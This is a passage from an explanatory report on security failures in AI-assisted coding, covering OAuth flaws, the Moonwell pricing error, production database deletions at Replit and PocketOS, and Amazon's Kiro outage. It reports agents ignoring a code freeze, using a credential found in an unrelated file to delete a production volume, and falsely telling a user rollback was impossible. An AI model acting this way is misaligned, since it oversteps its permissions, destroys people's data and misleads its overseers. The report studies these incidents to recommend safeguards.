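Developers usually test a login by confirming that a legitimate user can get in. This test can't detect a missing security check meant to keep everyone else out, because a legitimate user gets in with or without it.

| Request | Correct response | Did the flawed version respond correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop asks for a code at its registered address | Send the code | Yes |
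| Someone uses the shop's ID with an unregistered address | Refuse | No |
| A Moltbook user reads their own messages | Show them | Yes |
| A stranger asks for everyone's messages | Return nothing | No |

The second and fourth rows are negative tests, which pass only if the system rejects the request. Few people write such tests unless they set out to, because they have to imagine a request that no honest user would make.

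Willison (2024) describes an example from his own site. He had Claude write a program that logged him in through his GitHub account, pasted it into Cloudflare and found that it worked. Someone then pointed out a problem that his own successful login could not have revealed. The program never checked a value called `state`, which ties the end of a login to the browser that started it. Without that check, an attacker can make a victim's browser complete a login that the attacker began.

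In an agent loop, feedback from functional tests can push the agent towards insecure code, because the tests fail when a database rule is so strict that it blocks a real user but pass when the rule is missing. For example, an agent that sees an empty page where messages should be might remove the rule to make them appear.

Negative tests have limits too. Suppose the shop had registered `https://prints.example` and the library checked only that the return address began with that text. The library would correctly refuse `https://attacker.example`, so a simple negative test would pass, but it would also accept `https://prints.example.attacker.net`, which belongs to someone else. A test suite can try only a sample of the possible bad requests, and a specialist's experience helps mainly in choosing that sample. Madden's team at ForgeRock tried to reduce the guesswork by testing every combination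 of parameters, such as checking that a security property held for each signature method the product supported.

### How often AI-built applications have security flaws

The broadest recent figure comes from an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, cites the audit. "Vibe coding" originally meant accepting AI-written code with little inspection, but it now often covers any software that people build mainly by describing it in ordinary language.

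That figure counts applications with at least one flaw, so it depends heavily on their size. If an application must check permission in 50 places and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is still about 39%. An agent that writes most checks correctly can therefore still leave flaws in 90% of applications.

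The audit's headline figure also counts a slightly biased random number and an open database equally, and there is no matching figure for applications that people wrote by hand. It is good evidence that an unreviewed application probably has a flaw, but weak evidence that AI writes worse code than people do. A more useful study would give agents and human developers the same login task, run functional and negative tests on the results, and count how many versions pass the functional tests but fail the negative ones. Jha and colleagues list shared benchmarks and methods for assessing vibe-coding security among the field's open problems.

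In their survey, Jha and colleagues sort agent use into six levels according to what the agent can do and what a person still approves. At level 2, a person sees each set of edits before accepting it, which is roughly how Varda worked. At level 3, the agent also runs commands, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine or connected services. At level 4, a person approves only the finished result, and flaws can reach shared systems before anyone has checked them. Jha and colleagues conclude that risk grows with the agent's authority to act, and that most existing defences rely on a model's judgement and address one threat at a time. They call for limits on authority that software can enforce. For a login system, such a limit could let an agent write pages that use the access rules but not change the rules.

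### What the missed flaws mean for expert review

The commit history is evidence that expert review of authentication code adds some protection, even though Cloudflare's reviewers missed one of the best-known checks in OAuth. Varda removed two faults that would have let anyone with a copy of the database decrypt it. Without him, the library would have shipped with those faults too. In the earlier review formula, his chance q of catching a harmful change was well above zero and well below one. Nobody can calculate it from this case, because the number of undiscovered flaws is unknown.

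Human-written OAuth code can also be insecure. Madden recalled hundreds of security bugs in ForgeRock's OAuth product, despite hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every change and very careful expert review. He thought Cloudflare's library was probably no worse than if a person had written it, although he knew engineers who would have done better. His case for close human attention therefore applies to OAuth code whether a person or an AI writes it.

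Varda noticed the spare key and the reused hash, which were visible in the code, but the missing return-address check left no faulty line to notice. He had thought about the requirement so much that he may have assumed the check was there. Someone who reads code from top to bottom judges only the lines that exist. To find a missing check, a reviewer has to start from the standard and look for the line that enforces each requirement.

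That is slow work, but OAuth's requirements are public and finite. If writing the library by hand would have taken three weeks (15 working days), finishing it in five days with Claude saved ten. Spending two more days tracing each requirement would still have saved Cloudflare eight. Agents could do part of that work by drafting a negative test for each "MUST NOT", and a specialist could then check that the tests cover the right behavior.

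### What would have prevented each failure

The two projects lacked different things.

| Measure | Cloudflare's return-address flaw | Moltbook's open database |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist reviewer | Had one, who missed it | Would very likely have found it, as Wiz did in minutes |
| Checklist from the standard or supplier | Would have prompted a search for the missing line | Would have worked if the founder had known to use it |
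| Negative test | One request with an unregistered address | One request per table without logging in |
| Secure default | Little help, since the library itself had to supply the check | Would have kept every table closed until someone opened it |

The easiest remedy for Cloudflare was a negative test. The engineers already knew the rule, and a test would have caught the omission without relying on anyone's memory and protected the check from later changes. This matters more for a library than for a single website, because everyone who builds on a library inherits its mistakes. Version 0.0.5 had about 59,000 downloads a week at one point, including automated installations.

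Requiring human approval for authentication changes would have helped Moltbook's founder little if he had been the approver. Jha and colleagues note that people with limited programming knowledge may struggle to find vulnerabilities in the applications they build. An approver who doesn't know that Row Level Security exists won't notice that it is off. Wiz therefore recommends that AI assistants turn it on whenever they create a Supabase database, and that hosting platforms scan for unsafe settings before an application goes live. With Row Level Security on, a missing access rule is easy to notice because the site shows no data until somebody writes one.

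Suppliers sometimes knowingly choose the less safe default. In March 2026, Cloudflare's library still accepted by default a weaker form of PKCE, in which the shop sends its secret unscrambled. Cloudflare acknowledged in its notes that this form offers no cryptographic protection, but kept it on so that existing applications would continue to work. A developer starting a new application has no such reason to leave it on.

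Moltbook's repair also shows why access tests should cover the whole database instead of just the table where someone found a problem. An application with 10 tables, four operations on each (read, add, change and delete) and three kinds of visitor (a stranger, another user and the owner) has 120 combinations, which a script can test in seconds after every change. Someone still has to decide which combinations to allow. For example, a stranger may read public posts but not private messages, and only an owner may delete an account. The list of permissions is short enough for a person to read in full, and reviewing it is a better use of a specialist's time than reviewing the login page's layout. As with architecture rules, an agent can write the code and tests that enforce the list, while a person approves changes to the list itself.

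## Payment code and the Moonwell pricing error

A login check accepts or rejects a user, but payment code also has to calculate the right amount. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, began valuing a coin worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Claude had helped write the code change that caused the error. An automated reviewer and human reviewers had passed the change, and Moonwell's community had approved its release with 99.1% of the votes cast.

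### What a price feed does

Moonwell's customers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, enforce the terms of each loan and read the collateral's price from a feed called an oracle. When a borrower's collateral is worth too little compared with the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of about the same value. This is called liquidation, and it protects Moonwell's lenders as long as the price is correct.

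The coin in this case was cbETH, which represents ether (ETH) that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. Because of those rewards, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. A feed that reports its price in dollars has to multiply two numbers:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × about $1,964 per ETH ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, explains that the new feed used only the first number. Moonwell's programs therefore read 1.12 as a price in dollars.

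### How the wrong price moved money

Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. At the wrong price, the collateral counted as $11.20, too little to support the loan, so a stranger could repay $11.20 of the debt and take all 10 coins. The borrower would lose the $22,000 deposit but keep the $10,000, a net loss of $12,000. The remaining $9,988.80 of the loan would be what lenders call bad debt, because it would have no collateral behind it and the borrower would have little reason to repay.

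Automated traders constantly look for such openings, and they began liquidating loans as soon as the change took effect. At the wrong price, they had to repay only about $1,200 of debt to take 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. A smaller group deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH, which was now priced at almost nothing, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident. If Moonwell lent up to 80% of a deposit's value, for example, $100 would have been enough to borrow 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000.

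The bad debt came to $1,779,045 across 11 currencies, including $1.03 million in cbETH, the kind of debt the second group left. Most reports give this total, rounded to $1.78 million, as the loss, but it excludes what borrowers lost. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) puts the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. That is more than the 1,096 coins were worth at $2,200, perhaps because the plan covers liquidations up to 18 February.

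Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the error within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. That stopped new loans, but liquidations of existing ones continued. Correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could skip them. Such a delay gives users time to object to a bad change, but here it held up the correction. Moonwell's voters could have authorized someone in advance to pause liquidations in an emergency. A pause is also risky, because real losses would build up if prices were falling, but it sends no money to anyone.

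### What the reviews missed

Pull request 578 was meant to be a routine change. It switched Moonwell's remaining markets on two blockchains to a new kind of feed from the data supplier Chainlink, but one setting was wrong because it left out a multiplication. GitHub's Copilot, the automated reviewer, read all four changed files and left four comments, none about this error.

Rekt also lists Claude's contributions, including a test that each price was greater than zero. That test would catch a negative price but accept $1.12. A test that cbETH cost between $1,000 and $5,000 would have failed at once, as would a test comparing the new feed with the one it replaced.

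Approvals that share a blind spot add much less protection than independent ones. If Copilot, the human reviewers and the voters had each had an independent 50% chance of catching the fault, only one such fault in eight would have got through all three. But Copilot and the human reviewers read the same code, and the fault was a missing step, like Cloudflare's missing return-address check. The voters probably assumed that the engineers had already checked the details.

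All of them would have been more likely to catch the error if they had seen the resulting price. A line reading "cbETH: $2,200 now, $1.12 after this change" takes seconds to read, and anyone who knows roughly what the coin costs would have stopped the release. For payment changes, a team can generate this comparison automatically and put it at the top of the approval request. It could show the old and new price of each coin, or the old and new total of 100 sample orders.

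Moonwell already had a reason to check for implausible prices. In November 2025, another of its feeds valued one coin at 1,649,934 ETH, which left the service with $3.7 million in bad debt. Protos attributes that error to a hack at another service, while Rekt attributes it to the same missing multiplication. A limit on plausible prices would have caught it in either case.

Price limits that run continuously are harder to set than a check at release, because prices sometimes do collapse. If a feed rejects the true price, people can borrow against collateral that has lost its value. These limits also can't determine which coins to accept as collateral. The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base* describes how, in August 2026, an attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded coin that Moonwell accepted as collateral, then borrowed against it. Accepting that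 coin was a decision for Moonwell's voters, and reviewing the code would not have shown that it was unwise.

### Whether AI caused the error

The change carried the label "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", and the incident quickly became an example of the dangers of AI-written code. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude co-wrote.

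Headlines overstate the evidence that Claude wrote the pricing error. A co-author label applies to a whole commit and does not identify who wrote each line. Rekt concludes that "the AI made the error", but it lists only small fixes as Claude's contributions, not the price calculation. The record does show that Claude worked on the change and did not report the fault.

Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to the label, also pointed out that the person behind the AI makes the decisions and reviews the code. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes the code as at least partly AI-made and reports that Pashov softened his initial criticism. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy argued that an automated test suite should catch such an error whoever wrote it, and that Moonwell's did not check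 whether prices were sensible. He also gave Claude the pull request and asked which oracle address was incorrect. His question revealed that there was a fault, so a correct answer would not show that Claude would find it in a routine review.

AI may have contributed less directly, through the amount of code. Protos reported that critics had noticed more than 1,000 commits from the previous week on the contributor's GitHub profile. Over a 40-hour week, that is more than one every 2.4 minutes. Nobody could have read changes carefully at that pace, but many may have been tiny or for other projects, so the count does not prove that reviewers were overloaded.

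A single incident can't show whether AI makes pricing errors more likely. That would take a comparison of many price feeds written with and without AI. Either way, the remedy is a price check, which does not depend on who wrote the formula.

### Why payment mistakes are hard to undo

Moonwell could correct its feed in five days, but repaying people takes far longer. Its plan offered borrowers about $310,000 at once and the remaining $2.37 million from future fees over 12 months, according to a report that the exchange MEXC republished. In late August, The Defiant found that repayment was still unresolved for people who had supplied cbETH, and some of them could not withdraw their coins.

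Mistakes in ordinary payments are easier to correct, but rolling back the code does not return the money there either. A card refund is a separate payment that may arrive days later, after the original charge has overdrawn the customer's account. If a bank transfer has settled in the wrong account, the sender may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back.

### Why tests miss payment errors

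Many payment errors appear only when something else goes wrong at the same time. Suppose a shop's server asks a payment provider to charge a customer $40, and the provider's reply gets lost. The shop's code treats the missing reply as a failed charge and tries again.

| Event | Shop's record | Customer's card |
|---|---|---|
| The shop requests a $40 charge | Waiting | Charged $40 |
| The reply gets lost | No answer after 10 seconds | Charged $40 |
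| The shop sends the request again | Waiting | Charged $80 |
| The second reply arrives | Paid $40 | Charged $80 |

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to the payment. If the provider receives a second request with the same label, it returns the first result without charging again. An agent can add this protection but mistakenly create a new label for every attempt, so the provider treats a retry as a new payment and charges again.

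Most tests would pass with either version, because they use a stand-in for the provider that always answers. To find the fault, a test needs a stand-in that records the charge but withholds its first reply, and the test must then count the charges. If one reply in 10,000 goes missing, a shop that takes 500,000 payments a month would charge about 50 customers twice each month. Few of them would complain on the day of the release, so the team might well conclude that the release had gone smoothly.

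Rounding can also make refunds add up to the wrong total. Say a shop sells three mugs for $10 and lets customers return them one at a time. If the code rounds each refund down to $3.33, a customer who returns all three gets $9.99 back. If it rounds up to $3.34, the customer gets $10.02, more than they paid. A test that returns only one mug would not reveal either problem. The usual solution is to make the last refund cover whatever remains, but someone has to anticipate the problem first.

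Card-industry rules also limit realistic testing by forbidding real card numbers in test systems unless those systems are as well protected as the live one. Teams therefore test mainly with fake cards, and the first real lost reply is likely to affect a customer.

### What the card industry requires before release

Those rules come from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security requirements for businesses that handle card data. Its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, is the best-known formal requirement that a second person check payment code, though it does not apply to Moonwell's cryptocurrency loans. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still in force when the council asked for comments on it two years later.

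The rule on code review is more flexible than people often assume. WithPCI, a reference site on the standard, reproduces the text of requirement 6.2.3.1. If people review the code, then before release:

- someone other than the author, with knowledge of code review and secure programming, must review each change
- management must also review and approve it

The word "if" matters because the accompanying guidance allows manual reviews, automated reviews or a combination. "Management" can mean anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. The guidance warns that reviewing is tiring and works best on small amounts of code, and recommends monitoring reviewers' workload.

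A separate set of rules covers changes to live systems, however the team reviews its code. The business must track, authorise and test these changes, and have a way to return to a secure state if one fails. It must also separate development and production roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Accountants call this separation of duties. It means two people would have to collude to hide a theft, and each may notice the other's mistakes. In a small team, one person may hold both roles with extra controls, such as a developer account with limited access to production.

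### Whether an AI reviewer can satisfy the rule

An AI system can do the review, but it should not give the approval. The council's *AI Principles* accept AI for writing software, testing it and advising on an approval. They advise against giving AI any task that requires formal acceptance of responsibility, including management-level approval, because an AI system can't take responsibility. They also advise against automating everything from writing code to releasing it without a responsible person. The principles are guidance, but the standard is binding on the businesses it covers.

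So a company could count an AI tool as its automated review, but the tool could not replace the independent person in a manual review, because the rule requires "individuals" and the council states that AI systems are not human individuals. Someone must still authorise the release, though they need not decide on every change. For software patches, the council says a company might analyse the risk and then give anything from a blanket approval to separate approval for each system.

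When an agent writes the code, a literal reading of the rule makes the agent the author, so the developer who prompted it could count as the independent reviewer. That developer would then control both the writing and the review, which the rule is meant to prevent. It is safer to treat the developer as the author and have someone else review the change. The council's principle that a named person should answer for an AI system's actions supports this approach, although the standard does not settle the point.

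That may change. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the council asked businesses whether any requirements need attention because of AI, and its announcement, *Request for Comments*, describes the consultation as the start of the next version. For outside audits, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) already lets AI help examine documents but leaves the conclusions to a human assessor.

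Moonwell had much of what PCI DSS asks for, including an outside reviewer for the contributor's code and a separate approval before release. Separation of duties protects well against a dishonest or careless individual, but does little about an error that every participant overlooks. PCI DSS is also mainly concerned with stolen card data rather than whether a price is correct.

### Agents that spend money

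When an agent buys something itself, approval means checking that the customer agreed to that purchase, even if the code is sound. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives merchants a way to do this. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, AP2 produces proof of the customer's consent that a card network or bank can then act on, but does not move money itself.

The proof is a mandate, a digital record that the customer signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and altering the record invalidates it. An agent therefore can't raise a price from €80 to €180 after the customer signs.

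When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it to guarantee the items and price. The customer then reviews the basket and signs it too, according to PayPal's developer guide. This is ordinary approval of a single purchase, but the signatures provide better evidence if the parties later disagree.

A customer who won't be present for a purchase signs the conditions in advance. In an example from *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide by the payments company Worldline, a customer wants a new pair of trainers from a particular shop on release day if they cost less than €250. The agent can buy them at €239 without asking, but it has no authority to buy them at €260, and the merchant can see this from the mandate.

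These guides use the protocol's older names, Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate. AP2's current specification has a Checkout Mandate for what the customer is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for how they pay, with a receipt for each. According to *Agent Payments Protocol*, on the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, both mandates are open while the basket can still change and close when it is final.

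The latest release that Eco lists is version 0.2.0, from April 2026. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, another unofficial site, version 0.2 added support for payments made while the buyer is absent. In May, Google contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups are developing it. Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. There is little public evidence of everyday use so far. AP2's site offers developers sample code, and Worldline presents the protocol to merchants as something to prepare for.

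### How a spending limit replaces approval

Having a person approve each purchase reduces the chance of a bad one if that person pays attention, so the benefit depends on q in the earlier formula, the chance of catching a mistake. A spending limit caps L, the loss if nobody catches the mistake, and it works even when nobody is paying attention.

Suppose an office agent buys supplies 40 times a month for about €10 each. A manager who had to approve every order would soon click yes out of habit. With a monthly limit of €500, the manager decides once and knows the most the agent can spend in a month. A limit of €50 per order would be much weaker on its own, since a faulty agent could place 1,000 orders and spend €50,000. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests restricting total spending, purchase frequency, merchants and the lifetime of payment credentials. These restrictions work best together.

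Spending limits don't ensure that a purchase is sensible. An agent with a valid mandate can still buy trainers in the wrong size for €239. Customers' individual limits also don't protect the company that runs the agent. If 100,000 customers each allow €250, one bad update could cause the agent to misspend up to €25 million, so the company needs a limit across all customers and a way to stop purchases quickly.

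Code that enforces a spending limit is also payment code, and it can mix up units as Moonwell's feed did. Suppose a mandate stores €250 as 25,000 cents, and an agent writes a check that compares this number with prices in euros. The check would allow purchases of up to €25,000, all with valid signatures. A test purchase at €249 would succeed with or without this fault, so the team also needs to test that a purchase at €251 is rejected. As with access rules, a person should approve any later change to the limit or to the code that checks it.

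## Production databases deleted by agents at Replit and PocketOS

Moonwell's pricing error had to pass review and a vote before it cost anyone money, but an agent with direct access to live data can do damage in one step. This happened on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Both agents had been given written instructions that should have stopped them.

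### The deletion during a code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. He was building an app for it without a developer on Replit, where people create software by describing it to an agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his posts about Replit. On 17 July he called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that it was hiding bugs behind invented data, and then that it had deleted his database.

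The agent had a standing instruction, in a file called replit.md, to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes to production (Fortune, 2025). During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push` after its database queries came back empty. A script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match a description in the code, and it can delete tables missing from that description.

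SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles among the lost data. The agent could delete them because the app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had full access to it. SaaStr admits it never imagined the two shared a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. As The Stack pointed out, Replit had already documented that rollbacks covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to that information. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover in a few clicks.

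Some details are uncertain because they come from screenshots of the agent's later explanations, which are generated text rather than a log. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin published no timing for the command. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capitals about the freeze, but in The Register's report his remark about the warnings follows a complaint about fictional people in a database. However, NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

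Replit also began separating development and production databases automatically, at first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and announced a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything. Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure go live only when a user publishes the app, after Replit warns of possible data loss and the user approves.

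### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder described the incident a day later (Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes before release:

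1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
3. It sent Railway a request to delete a volume, which it identified only by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb".
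4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Crane could see. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

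More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company eventually did. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane had confirmed the recovery. The lasting damage was therefore mostly disruption.

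Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. It also promised to make each token's level of access clearer.

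### Why a written rule did not stop the agent

An instruction in a prompt makes some actions less likely, but it can't block a command the model has already issued. Railway's server never received PocketOS's rules. It checked whether the token was valid and permitted the deletion, and the token passed both checks.

The rules also had gaps. Crane quotes the agent's later explanation, which cites a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting provider. Another rule prohibited guessing, but to follow it the agent had to recognise that it was guessing.

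Rare breaches of instructions also add up, as rare mistakes in permission checks do. An agent that follows an instruction 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 situations that could lead it to do so. But if the agent has no permission to delete the database, the server rejects every attempt.

This protection fails if the agent finds another way in. Crane hadn't given the agent the token for this task, but it could read the file where he had stored the token. A team therefore has to check every credential the agent can reach, not only those the team meant to provide. Abdelwahab recommends a Railway service that gives agents short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, but overstates its protection by saying it leaves them no way to go rogue. An agent connected to this service could still pick up a more powerful token from a file.

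Prisma, which makes database tools, removed the reset command in version 8, as Will Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. An agent can no longer wipe a database by running that command in the wrong place, but if it has a full-access database login, it could still write its own deletion command.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table compares four common safeguards.

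| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production environments | Would have kept the agent away from live data | Already had staging, but the token also worked in production |
| Narrow credentials | Read-only access to live data would have stopped the deletion | A token limited to web addresses would have stopped it |
| Delayed deletion | Would help only if it covered deleted tables as well as whole databases | Would have let Crane cancel the deletion |
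| Backups stored elsewhere | A second route to recovery if the rollback had failed | Recent ones under a separate login would have shortened the disruption |

Separate environments work only if their credentials are separate too. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps could use the same database. Replit shut down the last of those shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss. Replit's separation covers only the databases it manages, so users who connect an outside database have to protect it themselves.

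Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access, though he admitted that the token creation page didn't make this choice obvious. But these limits mainly control where a token works. If the web addresses belonged to the production site, a token limited to that site might still have been able to delete its database. Crane's proposal to limit tokens by operation as well would prevent this.

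Delayed deletion suits obvious accidents like this one, which Crane noticed within ten minutes. During the delay, Railway emails administrators a link that cancels the deletion. The delay can confuse users. One saw a deleted volume still in the list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The delay also doesn't help when an agent makes a mistake inside a database without deleting it, such as emptying a table of bookings. Undoing that requires a history of the data or a recent backup.

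How much data a backup can restore depends on its age. If the rental firms took 200 bookings a day between them, a three-month-old backup would miss about 18,000 bookings, while one from the previous night would miss at most 200. It also matters who can delete the backup. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google mistakenly deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. Copies in another Google region did not help, and the fund recovered using a backup held by a different company.

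### Whether a person would have caught the mistake

Crane wants every destructive action to require confirmation that an agent cannot give itself, such as a reply to a text message. Programmers discussing his post on the forum Hacker News doubted that simply asking "Are you sure?" would help, because the agent could answer the question itself. They also objected that requiring a person every time would prevent teams from automating routine clean-up.

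Even if Railway had asked a person to approve the deletion, the request would not have shown that the volume was in production. It contained `volumeDelete` and an ID, but not the database's name. A careful reviewer could still have refused, because nobody had asked for a deletion. But the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had said the deletion would affect only staging, a reviewer who knew the task was in staging might well have approved it. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to look up the ID in Railway's dashboard.

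Lemkin would have had even less information to judge the command by. Nothing in `npm run db:push` indicates deletion or live data, and he didn't know that the app had only one database. During the freeze, he could have refused any change without understanding it, so an enforced approval step would probably have saved his data. On a normal working day, he might have approved the same command. A lock on all changes would have worked as well during the freeze, without requiring him to judge any command.

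The case of Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer, gives more support to human approval. According to Fortune (2026), a coding agent that was supposed to remove duplicates erased his production system because of a setup mistake on his new laptop. He later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Amazon Web Services, his hosting provider, helped him restore the data. A list of what the agent was about to delete could have revealed the mistake if it had distinguished live systems from duplicates.

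Hosting providers can supply that information because they know what each ID refers to. One Hacker News commenter had built interfaces where the first request deletes nothing and returns a list of affected items and a one-time code. The deletion happens only after a second request with that code. If the code goes to a person instead of the agent, the approval message could read "Delete the PocketOS production database and all its backups?" Someone working on staging would be unlikely to approve that by accident.

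Approval at this point would also take little time. A team that deletes one production database a month and spends five minutes checking each request would spend an hour a year. Asking for approval of every command would take far longer.

### Similar mistakes by people

People with the same access have made similar mistakes. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, meant to clear the data on a backup server but ran the command on the live one. He stopped it within a second or two, but GitLab lost about six hours of changes. Amazon blamed overly broad permissions, rather than AI, for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro.

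Abdelwahab argues that agents are riskier because they act faster and have a weaker sense of what they might damage. He also says that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. That is plausible, but Railway has an interest in attributing the loss to agents' behavior. GitLab's engineer did serious damage in only a second or two, so speed alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

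Newer models have not ended these incidents. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera has collected 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. But nobody knows how many times agents have worked with similar access and caused no harm. The rate would be about one in 530 if the 188 cases came from 100,000 such tasks, but about one in 53,000 if they came from 10 million. Published cases also leave out losses that companies kept quiet, so they can show how agents delete databases but not whether agents do it more often than people.

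## Amazon's outages and its return to mandatory review

After the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the platforms mainly limited what an agent could do. Amazon had an outage involving an agent in December 2025 and several failures of its shopping site in March 2026, and it responded partly by requiring more human review. Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to these failures.

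### The Kiro outage in December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked Kiro to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up that a service runs on. That can be a sensible repair on a test system that nobody is using, but in production customers lose the service until the new environment works.

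Amazon blamed the outage on a misconfigured role, the set of permissions under which a person or program acts. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only one of 39 regions and only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, objected that "one of 39" made the outage sound smaller than it was. His *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) points out that Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's separate mainland China division.

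The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to delete the environment as a repair, and the role gave it permission to do so. The agent at PocketOS also chose a destructive repair that its permissions allowed. Amazon's comparison with other developer tools is less convincing, because an engineer with the same role might never have considered deleting a live service. AWS itself warns on its security blog that excessive privileges can do more harm with agents, which act faster and at greater scale than people.

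It is less clear whether anyone approved the deletion. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, and that users configure what it may do. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention". The engineers may have switched the requests off, in which case nobody reviewed the deletion and requiring approval might have helped. Or someone may have approved the deletion and missed the danger, so another approval might have failed too.

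Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Read literally, the rule requires review of the access but not of each action that follows, so it works mainly as a check on permissions. For example, if an engineer asks for an afternoon's access to fix a fault in Cost Explorer, a colleague can ask why the role includes permission to delete the environment and insist that the permission be removed. But if the colleague approves the role as requested, nobody has to review what an agent using it does an hour later.

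### The retail outages of March 2026

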